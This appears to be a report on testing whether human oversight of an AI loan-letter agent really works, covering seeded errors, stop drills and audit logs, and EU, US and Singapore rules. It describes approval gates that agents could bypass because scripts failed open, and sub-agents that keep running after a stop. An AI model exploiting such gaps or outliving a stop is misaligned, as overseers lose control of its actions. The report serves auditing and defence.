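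Some planted errors turn out not to be errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports a hand check of 40 of its planted errors, which found 33 valid, 5 ambiguous and 2 not errors. At that rate, about 10 of 60 planted errors would be doubtful. If officers caught 48 of the 60 and all 10 doubtful ones were among the misses, the real catch rate would be 48 out of 50, or 96% instead of 80%.

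*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a design the bank could copy. Each paper had one clean version, for counting false alarms, and three versions with errors that ranged from subtle to blatant. The researchers spread the errors over several versions so that none had an unrealistic number. They warn that planted errors may still differ from natural ones.

Officers should review the cases with planted errors under their usual workload. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial briefs for planted errors such as transposed digits or another company's figure. It caught a third of them when it could look up only one line of the accounts, and all of them when it had nine lookups. The experiment did not involve people, but an officer with thirty cases waiting can also look up less for each one.

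About one of the bank's 100 letters a day is harmful. Adding one seed a day would double the share of bad letters to about 2% and take twelve weeks to produce 60 results. Adding ten a day would take little more than a week, but officers would soon expect errors and look harder than usual.

### What 48 out of 60 means

Suppose the officers catch 48 of the 60 seeds, or 80%. Another 60 seeds would probably give a different figure. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With *x* as the share caught, *n* as the number of seeds and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

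[*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 48 out of 60, this gives 0.782 ± 0.100, or about 68% to 88%. Even the lower end is far above the 20% at which the bank's reviews break even, so the bank can keep them with some confidence. It could have learned this with fewer seeds, since 12 caught out of 20 gives an interval of 39% to 78%.

Comparing two review screens takes many more seeds. The bank would need about 290 with each screen to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new one had lowered the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

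A perfect result also leaves some doubt. If officers miss a share *m* of errors, the chance that they catch all 60 seeded errors is (1 − *m*)^60. This falls to 5% when *m* is 4.9%, so a test with no misses is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 5%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of seeded errors.

The average can hide a low catch rate for subtle errors. Suppose the bank planted 20 blatant, 20 clear and 20 subtle errors, and officers caught 20, 18 and 10 of them. The total is still 48, but officers missed half of the subtle errors, which are more like a misread bonus than the others are. The interval for the subtle errors alone runs from 30% to 70%. All these intervals assume that the results are independent. If one officer handled 40 of the 60 planted errors, the intervals mostly reflect her performance.

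Seeded errors test reviewers only on the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore suggests also having people assess past cases with enough time and resources, and comparing their findings with what reviewers catch under a normal load. For example, a senior officer could spend an hour on each of 50 letters already sent. This is slow, and she may find no harmful letters if only one in 100 is harmful, but it can reveal kinds of error that the bank did not anticipate.

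### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

A low catch rate does not explain why officers miss errors. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can reliably reduce a system's risks only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it requires | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The officer can change what happens | Whether a letter she rejects can still go out by another route |
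| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the case and her options | Whether she could have found the planted error from what she saw |
| Self-control | She can decide freely and act on her decision | Whether catches fall late in her shift or when the queue is long |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Whether her targets reward her for approving quickly |

All four are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. A stop button that doesn't work gives a person what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Conflicting duties and paperwork can both undermine her intentions. If the bank requires a written report for every rejection but none for an approval, an officer who can't quite explain her doubts may approve the letter anyway.

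Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. By that standard, a bank can't fairly blame an officer for a letter she had no means of stopping. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether reviewers who meet the conditions catch more errors. The conditions are still a good guide to what needs fixing, since training won't help an officer whose screen leaves out the pay slip.

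### An approval queue that failed its own audit

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a queue she built to hold decisions that her agents were not permitted to make. An agent could prepare an action but was then supposed to wait for a person. When she audited the queue, she found ways around it. Some scripts failed open, meaning that they let an action through when a component they needed was missing. Commands could also run without the queue's checks. The system could therefore report that it had an approval step even when that step had no power to stop an action.

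Another of Jarmak's controls was meant to prevent an agent from changing code until someone had reproduced the fault. It stopped working when one program was missing from the computer. These are two cases from one engineer's systems, so they can't show how common the problem is. But she had designed the queue specifically to keep those decisions with people, and she couldn't learn about the gaps just from having it in place.

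Jarmak's remedy is to make parts of the gate fail on purpose. In the bank's case, engineers would copy the workflow into a closed environment with a dummy mailing service, then switch off the list of approvals, the sign-in service and the other components one at a time. After each change they would approve, reject, edit and cancel a letter, let a request expire, and try to reuse an old approval. They would also try to send the letter by other routes. The gate passes only if the dummy service never receives a letter without a valid approval. Engineers should not do this on the live system, where a failed test would send real letters.

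They should also ask the officers which risk they think they are checking for. If an officer believes that other software has already verified the income, she will read the letter for tone and spelling.

### Stop drills

The gate test covers only letters that should never leave, so the bank also runs a stop drill to check whether somebody can halt letters already going out. The bank prepares a batch of dummy letters that its mailing system will print into a tray in its own building, introduces an address fault, and lets the alarm go off without telling the manager on duty in advance. She must stop the batch using her own account because, as Jarmak points out, a demonstration by an administrator doesn't show what the responsible person can do.

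Timing should end when the last letter leaves, because that may be well after the screen shows everything has stopped. In its earlier plan, the bank assumed that sending would stop completely after 155 seconds, by which time about 52 wrong letters would have gone out. A drill at 20 letters a minute might go like this.

| Event | Seconds after the fault | Letters sent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm goes off | 30 | 10 |
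| Manager opens it | 95 | 32 |
| Manager presses stop | 210 | 70 |
| Screen shows "stopped" | 212 | 71 |
| Last letter leaves | 290 | 97 |

The manager took a minute longer than planned, and the mailing system printed 20 extra letters in that time. The stop itself took 80 seconds instead of 5 because the system kept printing letters it already held, which added another 25. A drill that ended when the screen changed would have missed the second problem. Staff should then check whether the customer records match the letters in the tray, and practise restarting the run.

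Later drills can add complications, such as a named manager who is on holiday or a sub-agent that keeps running after the main agent has stopped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests injecting faults such as corrupted intermediate outputs, delayed responses and tools that contradict each other, then measuring whether the system keeps the fault from spreading, makes it worse or recovers.

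Drills with people are too rare to give a reliable failure rate and are mainly useful for finding broken parts. If the stop works in five drills in a row, it could still fail up to 45% of the time, by the same calculation as for the seeds. The technical part of the stop needs no manager, so software can test it every night, and 300 successes in a row would lower the upper limit on its failure rate to about 1%.

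### Reconstruction drills

A reconstruction drill tests whether people can use a log, whereas the auditability measures described earlier count what it contains. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends asking reviewers to reconstruct a sample of completed runs, including what happened and why, what evidence the agent and the staff used, and where somebody could have intervened. The bank then scores the reviewers' accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs and confidence.

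The investigators should be people who took no part in the run, because participants will fill gaps in the log from memory. Someone else has to prepare the correct answers in advance from sources other than the log, such as the mailing service's receipts and interviews with the officers. Investigators should get credit for answering "The record does not show this" when that is true, but not for a lucky guess.

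Suppose two auditors get the incomplete log of case 4417, which omits the first officer's rejection. They find the documents, both scores, the approval and the letter within forty minutes. But they take the second scoring for a routine repeat, miss the handoffs to and from the first officer, and report that they are 90% sure of their account. The bank should worry more about that confidence than about the missing entry, because auditors who are sure of a wrong account will stop looking.

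For each wrong answer, the bank should find out whether the information was in the log. If it was, the auditors need better search tools or training. If it wasn't, the software has to record more. At least one case in each drill should be as old as the oldest complaint the bank expects, because deleted documents and retired model versions cause trouble in old cases.

### Following one letter from permission to appeal

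Each of these tests covers one feature, so a workflow can pass them all and still let an applicant down because the features don't connect. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) propose following a single action through seven stages to find where the connection breaks. The example below does this for the letter in case 4417, assuming the bank has since completed its log.

| Stage | Question | The bank's answer |
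|---|---|---|
| Permission | Who authorised what? | The loans department lets the agent send letters that an officer has approved |
| Action | Which change mattered? | The mailing service accepted a letter offering €8,000 |
| Trace | What connects the request to the effect? | The log entry links the letter to the approval and the exact text |
| Checkpoint | Where could someone still stop it? | At the second officer's review, before dispatch |
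| Validation | What independent evidence supported it? | Three months of deposits matched the corrected income |
| Recovery | How can the bank repair a mistake? | It can send a correction and reopen the application |
| Contestation | How can the applicant get a review? | He can phone a general number; the letter has no case number |

The process fails at the last stage, when the applicant phones the bank. The clerk who answers finds an approved loan under his name. She can't open the log or reopen the case, so she tells him that an officer approved the letter. The bank has the evidence and the means to correct a mistake, but the applicant has no way to use them. The bank could print the case number on every letter and send complaints to someone who can read the record and change the decision. To test this fix, an employee could phone with only a letter and see how long it takes to reach that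 person.

The bank should repeat the exercise for each type of action, since a checkpoint for refusals may not cover requests for missing pay slips. It should also check how the process works for people who never applied. For example, an applicant's partner whose bank statement the agent misread may not know there is anything to challenge.

Shi and DiFranzo looked for these stages in 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 described monitoring or traces. Only 6 were clear about where a checkpoint came, 4 about how the validator was independent, 2 about how to recover from a wrong action, and 1 about how to contest it. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have unpublished controls. Still, the counts fit the bank's finding that the stages nearest the applicant get the least attention.

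### Checklists and tests as proof of compliance

An auditor can assess whether human oversight works using documents or test results, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes as two ends of a range. With a checklist, the auditor might check whether the person overseeing the system has been trained, whether they have been told that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, that person would monitor the system for a set time while the auditor recorded whether they detected bad outputs and overrode them correctly.

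| | Checklist | Empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Little staff time, though nobody can list every requirement | Planning, expertise in studying people, and repetition after changes |
| What it can establish | That a feature or procedure exists | How well it worked in the conditions tested |
| Main risk | The auditor assumes that oversight works because the boxes are ticked | The result does not carry over to other staff, systems or tasks |

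Jarmak's queue would have passed a check for human approval, and so would the testers in Anthropic's study who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Langer and colleagues add that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always justify its choices afterwards. But they also acknowledge that testing is costly, especially for small firms, and that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against. For example, two officers may disagree about whether a refusal was fair, so it is harder to score whether reviewers catch a planted "unfair" letter than whether they catch a planted wrong income.

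The cost depends on what the bank wants to know. At €10 a review, 60 seeds cost €600 in officers' time. Building and checking the seeds adds 30 hours of work if each takes half an hour. Comparing two screens, with 290 seeds each, would cost nearly ten times as much, so a small lender might reasonably rely on published research instead.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using tests where a checklist gives no clear result. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes a more detailed version. A bank first uses its own documents to state what an agent may do and which controls contain it. It then tests those statements in its own environment, and at the highest level an independent assessor runs the same tests. Riskier agents need the higher levels. In one example, a loan agent needs a person's approval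 for every material action, and the claim that people really supervise it fails if the approval logs show that they approve reflexively.

Test results also go out of date. Under this proposal, a new model, an extra tool, wider access or a weakened control can invalidate all or part of the claim. For the loan workflow, a new model would require fresh seeds because it will make different mistakes, and a new mailing system would require another stop drill.

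## What the law and standards require

The EU's AI Act probably contains the most detailed legal duties on human oversight of AI. It requires certain AI systems to record events automatically and to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't mention seeded tests or stop drills. Technical standards are meant to explain how a company can show that it has met these requirements, but most are still drafts.

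### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

The duties on logging and oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, border control and credit scoring. The second covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The loan workflow belongs to the first group because it assesses people's creditworthiness. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a human decision, but not systems that profile people, so the duties apply to the bank even though an officer makes the final decision.

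The Act divides the duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds the workflow for its own use is both. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes the rule that a company that gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of the resulting system. A bank that buys an ordinary office agent and uses it to assess loans would therefore take on the provider's duties. If the original supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses, the supplier doesn't have to hand over its documentation.

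These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready.

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |
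| Systems already in use before those dates | Once their design changes significantly |
| Systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A bank could try to rely on the third row by launching its workflow early and leaving it unchanged. That would be hard to keep up, because the bank will want to replace the model within a year or two, and a new model would plausibly count as a significant change.

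The amendment did not change Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, the four that matter most here. Its list of changes skips from Article 11 to 17, then to 25 and 27. It did relax a related duty in Article 4, which now requires companies to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have competence and training.

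The duties for regulated products may still shrink. The European Union has told the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws that protect people at least as well can apply instead of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. This could affect the logging and oversight rules for medical devices, but not for loan workflows.

### Logging under Article 12

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must record events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring of the system after release, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

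None of these purposes is to explain a decision to the person it affects. The applicant in case 4417 wants to know why the bank offered him €8,000 instead of €12,000. A log could help engineers spot a faulty system but omit the first officer's rejection, which the applicant would need to know about.

The article lists log fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Logs for these systems must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

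### Oversight under Article 14

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, which has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it, and notice when something is wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
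- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. At the bank, the provider would build the button that holds all letters into the software and put the rule that a second officer covers the lunch break in the instructions.

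The second item covers only awareness of automation bias, which does not ensure that officers catch errors. A provider might argue that a warning on the review screen satisfies it, but an officer who has read the warning forty times in a day may still approve a wrong letter.

The two-person rule in Article 14 is much stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

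Because reviewers tend to miss the same difficult cases, a second reviewer helps less than if their misses were independent. If two reviewers each missed 20% of errors independently, both would miss only 4%. In the bank's example test, officers missed none of the blatant errors, 10% of the clear ones and 50% of the subtle ones. If two such officers review every case and their misses are independent within each group, both miss 0%, 1% and 25%, or about 9% overall.

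### Keeping the logs and assigning the overseers

Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer must each keep the automatic logs they control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The technical documentation, which describes the system rather than its runs, must remain available for ten years.

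Six months is a short time to keep logs for a loan. The bank sent the letter in case 4417 on 14 October 2026, so under that rule alone it could delete the entry in mid-April 2027, about when the applicant complained. But banks have to keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires, so the periods in that law matter more than the six months.

The words "under their control" leave a gap when a workflow runs on another company's model. The model's supplier may hold a copy of every call, but if it isn't the provider of the loan system, Article 19 doesn't require it to keep those copies. The bank can address this in its contract with the supplier. Under Article 25, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information and technical access the provider needs. A bank that acts as provider may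 need the records itself, since authorities can ask it for the logs it controls.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to staff with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

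A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance also counts as meeting the monitoring duty. Osborne Clarke's text contains no such exception for the duty to assign competent overseers, so a bank couldn't cite its internal governance rules to justify assigning an officer who has no power to reject a letter. A provider or deployer that breaches its duties can face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

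### What the Act leaves open

The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, or even every refusal. Outside biometric identification, it lets the provider and deployer decide where to put review points, as long as oversight is effective and fits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. A bank could defend releasing small approvals automatically if it monitored the system and had a working way to stop it.

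The Act doesn't prescribe a log format. Article 12 doesn't require hash chains or a record of what a reviewer saw, and it doesn't specify which tool calls count as events. The Act also sets no maximum number of reviews per shift and no minimum catch rate. High-risk systems must pass tests against metrics and thresholds that the provider sets in advance, but the Act doesn't require those metrics to include the reviewer's performance.

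This flexibility is sensible in a law that covers both loan agents and X-ray software, but it makes compliance hard to judge. Langer and colleagues point out that it is unclear how often to re-evaluate oversight, or whether evidence of a failure should trigger a new assessment. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these requirements, and the amendment added Article 26 to the guidelines' scope.

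### Standards and their current status

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard written to support an EU law. Companies don't have to use it, but if they do, authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements it covers. A company that doesn't use the standard has to show by other means that its system complies.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a published standard creates this presumption only after the Commission has checked it against the Act and then published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, shows that by July 2026 the quality management standard for the Act, EN 18286, had been published, but the standards on logging and oversight were still in development.

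The international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along than its European companion. A vote on the standard, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), closed on 10 February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached the final draft stage in June. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the Act.

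| Standard | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging in AI systems generally | Final draft by June 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, for Article 12 | Out for comment since 28 May 2026, publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight, for Article 14 | Draft available in Germany since 7 August 2026, comments there closed on 7 October |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Guidance on human oversight | Draft in November 2025, still in development in July 2026 |

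The European drafts may move faster than usual. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies, announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that AI standards can skip the final vote if the comment round ends well. Comments from that round would then go into the next version. The first edition could therefore reach companies before the duties start in December 2027, but with known problems. A bank that designs its log around that edition should expect to revise the log.

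Even the final standards may not prescribe a log format. According to VDE's summary, the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 imposes no fixed schema, though an annex offers a sample structure that companies can adapt.

#### Logging requirements that depend on the hazard

Under prEN 18229-1, CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on logging, the requirements depend on the hazards a system could create. The provider lists hazardous situations, then checks each against a table of characteristics. The first characteristic is whether the harm would be irreversible. If so, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

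For the loan workflow, this could mean much more than six months. Suppose a wrongly refused applicant borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and learns of the mistake two years later, when another lender finds no fault with his income. He may be able to recover the extra interest, but not the flat he lost in the meantime. The draft's definition of harm also includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the person knows about it. An applicant who suffers discrimination may never suspect it, so the bank would have to consider how long it would take anyone to detect a pattern across many cases.

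In the draft, an "event" can be an expected change that fails to happen. This is useful for review points, because a missing approval leaves no trace unless the software records that it is missing.

The draft defines traceability for Article 12 more narrowly, as the ability of an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The loan agent in case 4417 could pass that test while misreading the bonus, because reading pay slips is within its intended purpose. A bank that wants to answer applicants needs more traceability than this standard would provide.

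#### Three classes of oversight measure

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, sorts measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, according to the table of contents published by DIN. At the bank, retrospective review could mean checking a monthly sample of letters already sent. An alert-triggered intervention could start when an applicant's stated income doesn't match the deposits. Continuous monitoring could mean that a manager watches the letters as they go out.

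Prior approval of every action isn't a separate class, which is consistent with the Act. The officer's review before step 7 doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings, although holding a letter because of a mismatch would fit under the second.

The draft treats awareness of automation bias and testing for it as separate matters. If the final standard keeps a real test, it would go much of the way toward requiring evidence that reviewers catch errors, rather than just a warning on the screen. The contents also include overload and conflict, the review of oversight assignments, and limits on how much remaining risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. Those limits matter because a provider can easily write "a trained person must check every output" and leave the customer to find the people.

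ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), the draft of standard 42105, deals with similar topics for all types of organisation. It extends TS 8200, the specification on controlling AI systems. Because it is guidance, it would not by itself give a bank the presumption of conformity.

#### Spain's guideline

The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers companies practical recommendations to use until the harmonised standards are ready. The version of 10 December 2025 predates the amended Act, and AESIA planned to update it afterwards. It also refers to an earlier plan for prEN 18229-1 that covered logging, transparency and oversight in one document. The standards bodies have since split that document into three. A bank should therefore check the guideline's dates and references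 before relying on it.

### Data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, so the bank can't wait until December 2027 to consider human review. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

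The three exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express his point of view and contest the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it riskier for a bank to assume that an officer's click takes its letters outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

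The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The court reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the lender's final step counted. The bureau would owe them no explanation because it hadn't made the decision, and the lender couldn't give one because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated the score.

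The judgment was about a score that one company sends to another, but its reasoning could also apply to the loan agent's draft, which an officer may follow just as closely. European data protection authorities had already advised in 2018 that human involvement must be more than token, and that the person involved needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

To test whether officers make the decisions themselves, the bank can seed their work with drafts it knows are wrong. This gives better evidence than how often officers follow the draft, since the draft may usually be right. If an officer almost never changes the outcome when the draft is wrong, the bank would have trouble arguing that a person made the decision.

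An applicant who is automatically approved for the full loan has little to contest, but one who asks for €12,000 and gets €8,000 has in effect been partly refused. The bank should therefore send any offer below the requested amount to an officer, however small the offer.

The right to human review also requires a usable record. In February 2025, in a case about a customer refused a mobile phone contract, the Court of Justice held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their data. Handing over a formula isn't enough. Copying out the agent's written reasoning would also be risky for the bank, because that reasoning may not give the real cause of the offer. For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to an explanation and a review of an assessment that involves automated processing. Its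 rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

### The duties applied to the loan workflow

The table treats the bank as both provider and deployer. The AI Act entries apply from 2 December 2027, while the GDPR entries apply now.

| Part of the workflow | Main duty | What the bank could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Assess the effects on fundamental rights, including oversight and complaints, and notify the authority (AI Act, Article 27) | Describe the officers' review, the stop and the route for complaints |
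| Step 1: application | Tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk AI system (Article 26) | Put a clear notice on the form |
| Step 2: extraction | Record relevant events (Article 12) and use relevant input data (Article 26) | Log the extracted figures and every correction |
| Step 3: bureau query | Account for automated decisions by the bureau (GDPR, Article 22, and SCHUFA) | Record how strongly the bureau's score influenced the result |
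| Steps 4 and 5: score and draft | Enable competent staff to interpret, disregard and override (AI Act, Articles 14 and 26) | Show the officer the documents and let her change the decision |
| Steps 6 and 7: letter | Avoid solely automated decisions, unless an exception applies (GDPR, Article 22); be able to stop safely (AI Act, Article 14) | Have an officer decide every refusal or reduced offer, and be able to hold the queue |
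| Step 8: customer record | Be able to reverse outputs (Article 14) and keep logs (Articles 19 and 26) | Keep the old entry, and store the logs for as long as financial law requires |
| After the letter | Explain the decision (Article 86) and allow human review where Article 22 of the GDPR requires it | Print the case number and give one team the power to reopen cases |

Article 27, in the first row, requires the bank to describe how it will implement oversight, but not to provide evidence that the oversight works. The amendment also lets the bank refer to its data protection assessment where the two overlap, which saves repetition but doesn't add a test of the oversight.

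### Requirements and guidance in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on overseeing AI systems. Its older rules on records are more specific than the AI Act in some respects, although they were not written for AI agents.

SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is mandatory for most federal information systems and voluntary for a private bank. Its control on audit records requires each record to show what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. A record of an agent's call to the mailing tool could easily include all of these details. But an investigator would not learn from them which draft the officer saw or which version of the loan policy applied, so the bank would have to add those fields.

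The catalogue also has a control on separation of duties, so that no one person has enough power to misuse a system unnoticed. For example, the people who administer access shouldn't also administer the audit functions. A related control requires two people to authorise selected actions. In the loan workflow, these controls support keeping the log under the internal audit department and would stop the agent from approving its own letters. Having a second agent approve them would meet the rule in little more than form if both agents ran on the same model and one administrator controlled both.

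In August 2025, NIST proposed versions of the SP 800-53 controls for AI systems, with separate use cases for single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation opened a public consultation on securing agents and launched an initiative on agent standards. These projects focus on security, identity and permissions. They would help a bank determine which agent sent a letter, but would be less useful for determining whether the officer noticed the wrong income.

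The closest American rule to the audit trail in case 4417 is Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations. Companies that keep required records electronically must have secure, computer-generated audit trails that show the time of each entry, change or deletion. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the trail must be kept as long as the record. A signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review or approval, and must be linked to its record so that nobody can transfer it to another.

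That last requirement prevents an approval from staying valid after the agent rewrites the letter. Part 11 also requires system checks that enforce the permitted order of steps, where appropriate. Since 2003, the FDA has used discretion in enforcing some of the audit trail provisions. These 1997 rules don't bind lenders, but a bank looking for tested wording on approvals will find more in them than in Article 12.

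Regulation B, which implements the US law against credit discrimination, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can ask for them. For consumer loans, lenders generally have to keep the application and the information they used for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. That is more than four times the AI Act's minimum for logs, although Regulation B covers the information behind the decision and not every action by an agent.

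### Singapore's guidance on agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary but deals with agents directly. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, and to define checkpoints where a person must approve its actions. Its examples of what may need approval include high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions such as making payments or deleting data.

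The framework gives more specific design guidance than Article 14. A bank that followed it would probably include a review before step 7, whereas under the AI Act it would have to infer the need for one from general wording about risk and autonomy. The framework also warns about automation bias and recommends checking regularly whether human oversight still works. But because it is voluntary, a refused applicant in Singapore can't rely on it to demand a review.

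### Green's objection

All these rules assume that a person given the right powers will use them well. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that this assumption is mostly false. He examined 41 policies from around the world on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" involvement, for instance through training or explanations.

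Green then compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often defer to it when it is wrong, and when they override it, they often make the result worse. Explanations and training don't reliably help. He concluded that people cannot perform the oversight the policies prescribe.

He also argues that such policies do harm, because they make it acceptable to use a faulty algorithm as long as somebody is supposedly checking it, and they let agencies and vendors blame that person when things go wrong. He proposes requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review both before the agency goes ahead.

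Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it doesn't rely on the overseer alone. Article 9 requires the provider to remove or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and only then to control the risks that remain. Article 14 describes oversight as a protection in particular against risks that persist despite the other requirements. These provisions answer, at least on paper, the charge that a human check excuses a bad system, but they don't show that the check works.

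Others would reject the word "cannot". The four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out imply that some reviewers can oversee a system effectively. The measured catch rates support a weaker version of Green's claim, since they varied widely with the task and the screen. For the bank, even an officer who catches one harmful letter in three would be worth her cost. But she would miss the other two, so a policy that treats her approval as proof of a sound decision would be wrong about most harmful letters.

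A third reply is that human review has purposes besides catching errors. An applicant may have a reason that the form has no field for, such as a month of unpaid leave to care for a parent, or may want to argue the case to somebody who can change the outcome. These are good reasons for a right to human review after a complaint, but weaker reasons for having an officer approve a hundred letters a day, because ten seconds per letter is too little time to properly consider an applicant's case.

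Green wrote about governments, and requiring his public review for every bank loan would be inappropriate. But his demand for evidence applies well to banks, and the AI Act only partly meets it. Under Article 27, the bank has to describe its oversight to the authority but doesn't have to show how many errors its officers catch. The test for automation bias in prEN 18229-3 could provide that evidence, depending on what the final text requires and whether companies have to repeat the test after the system changes.
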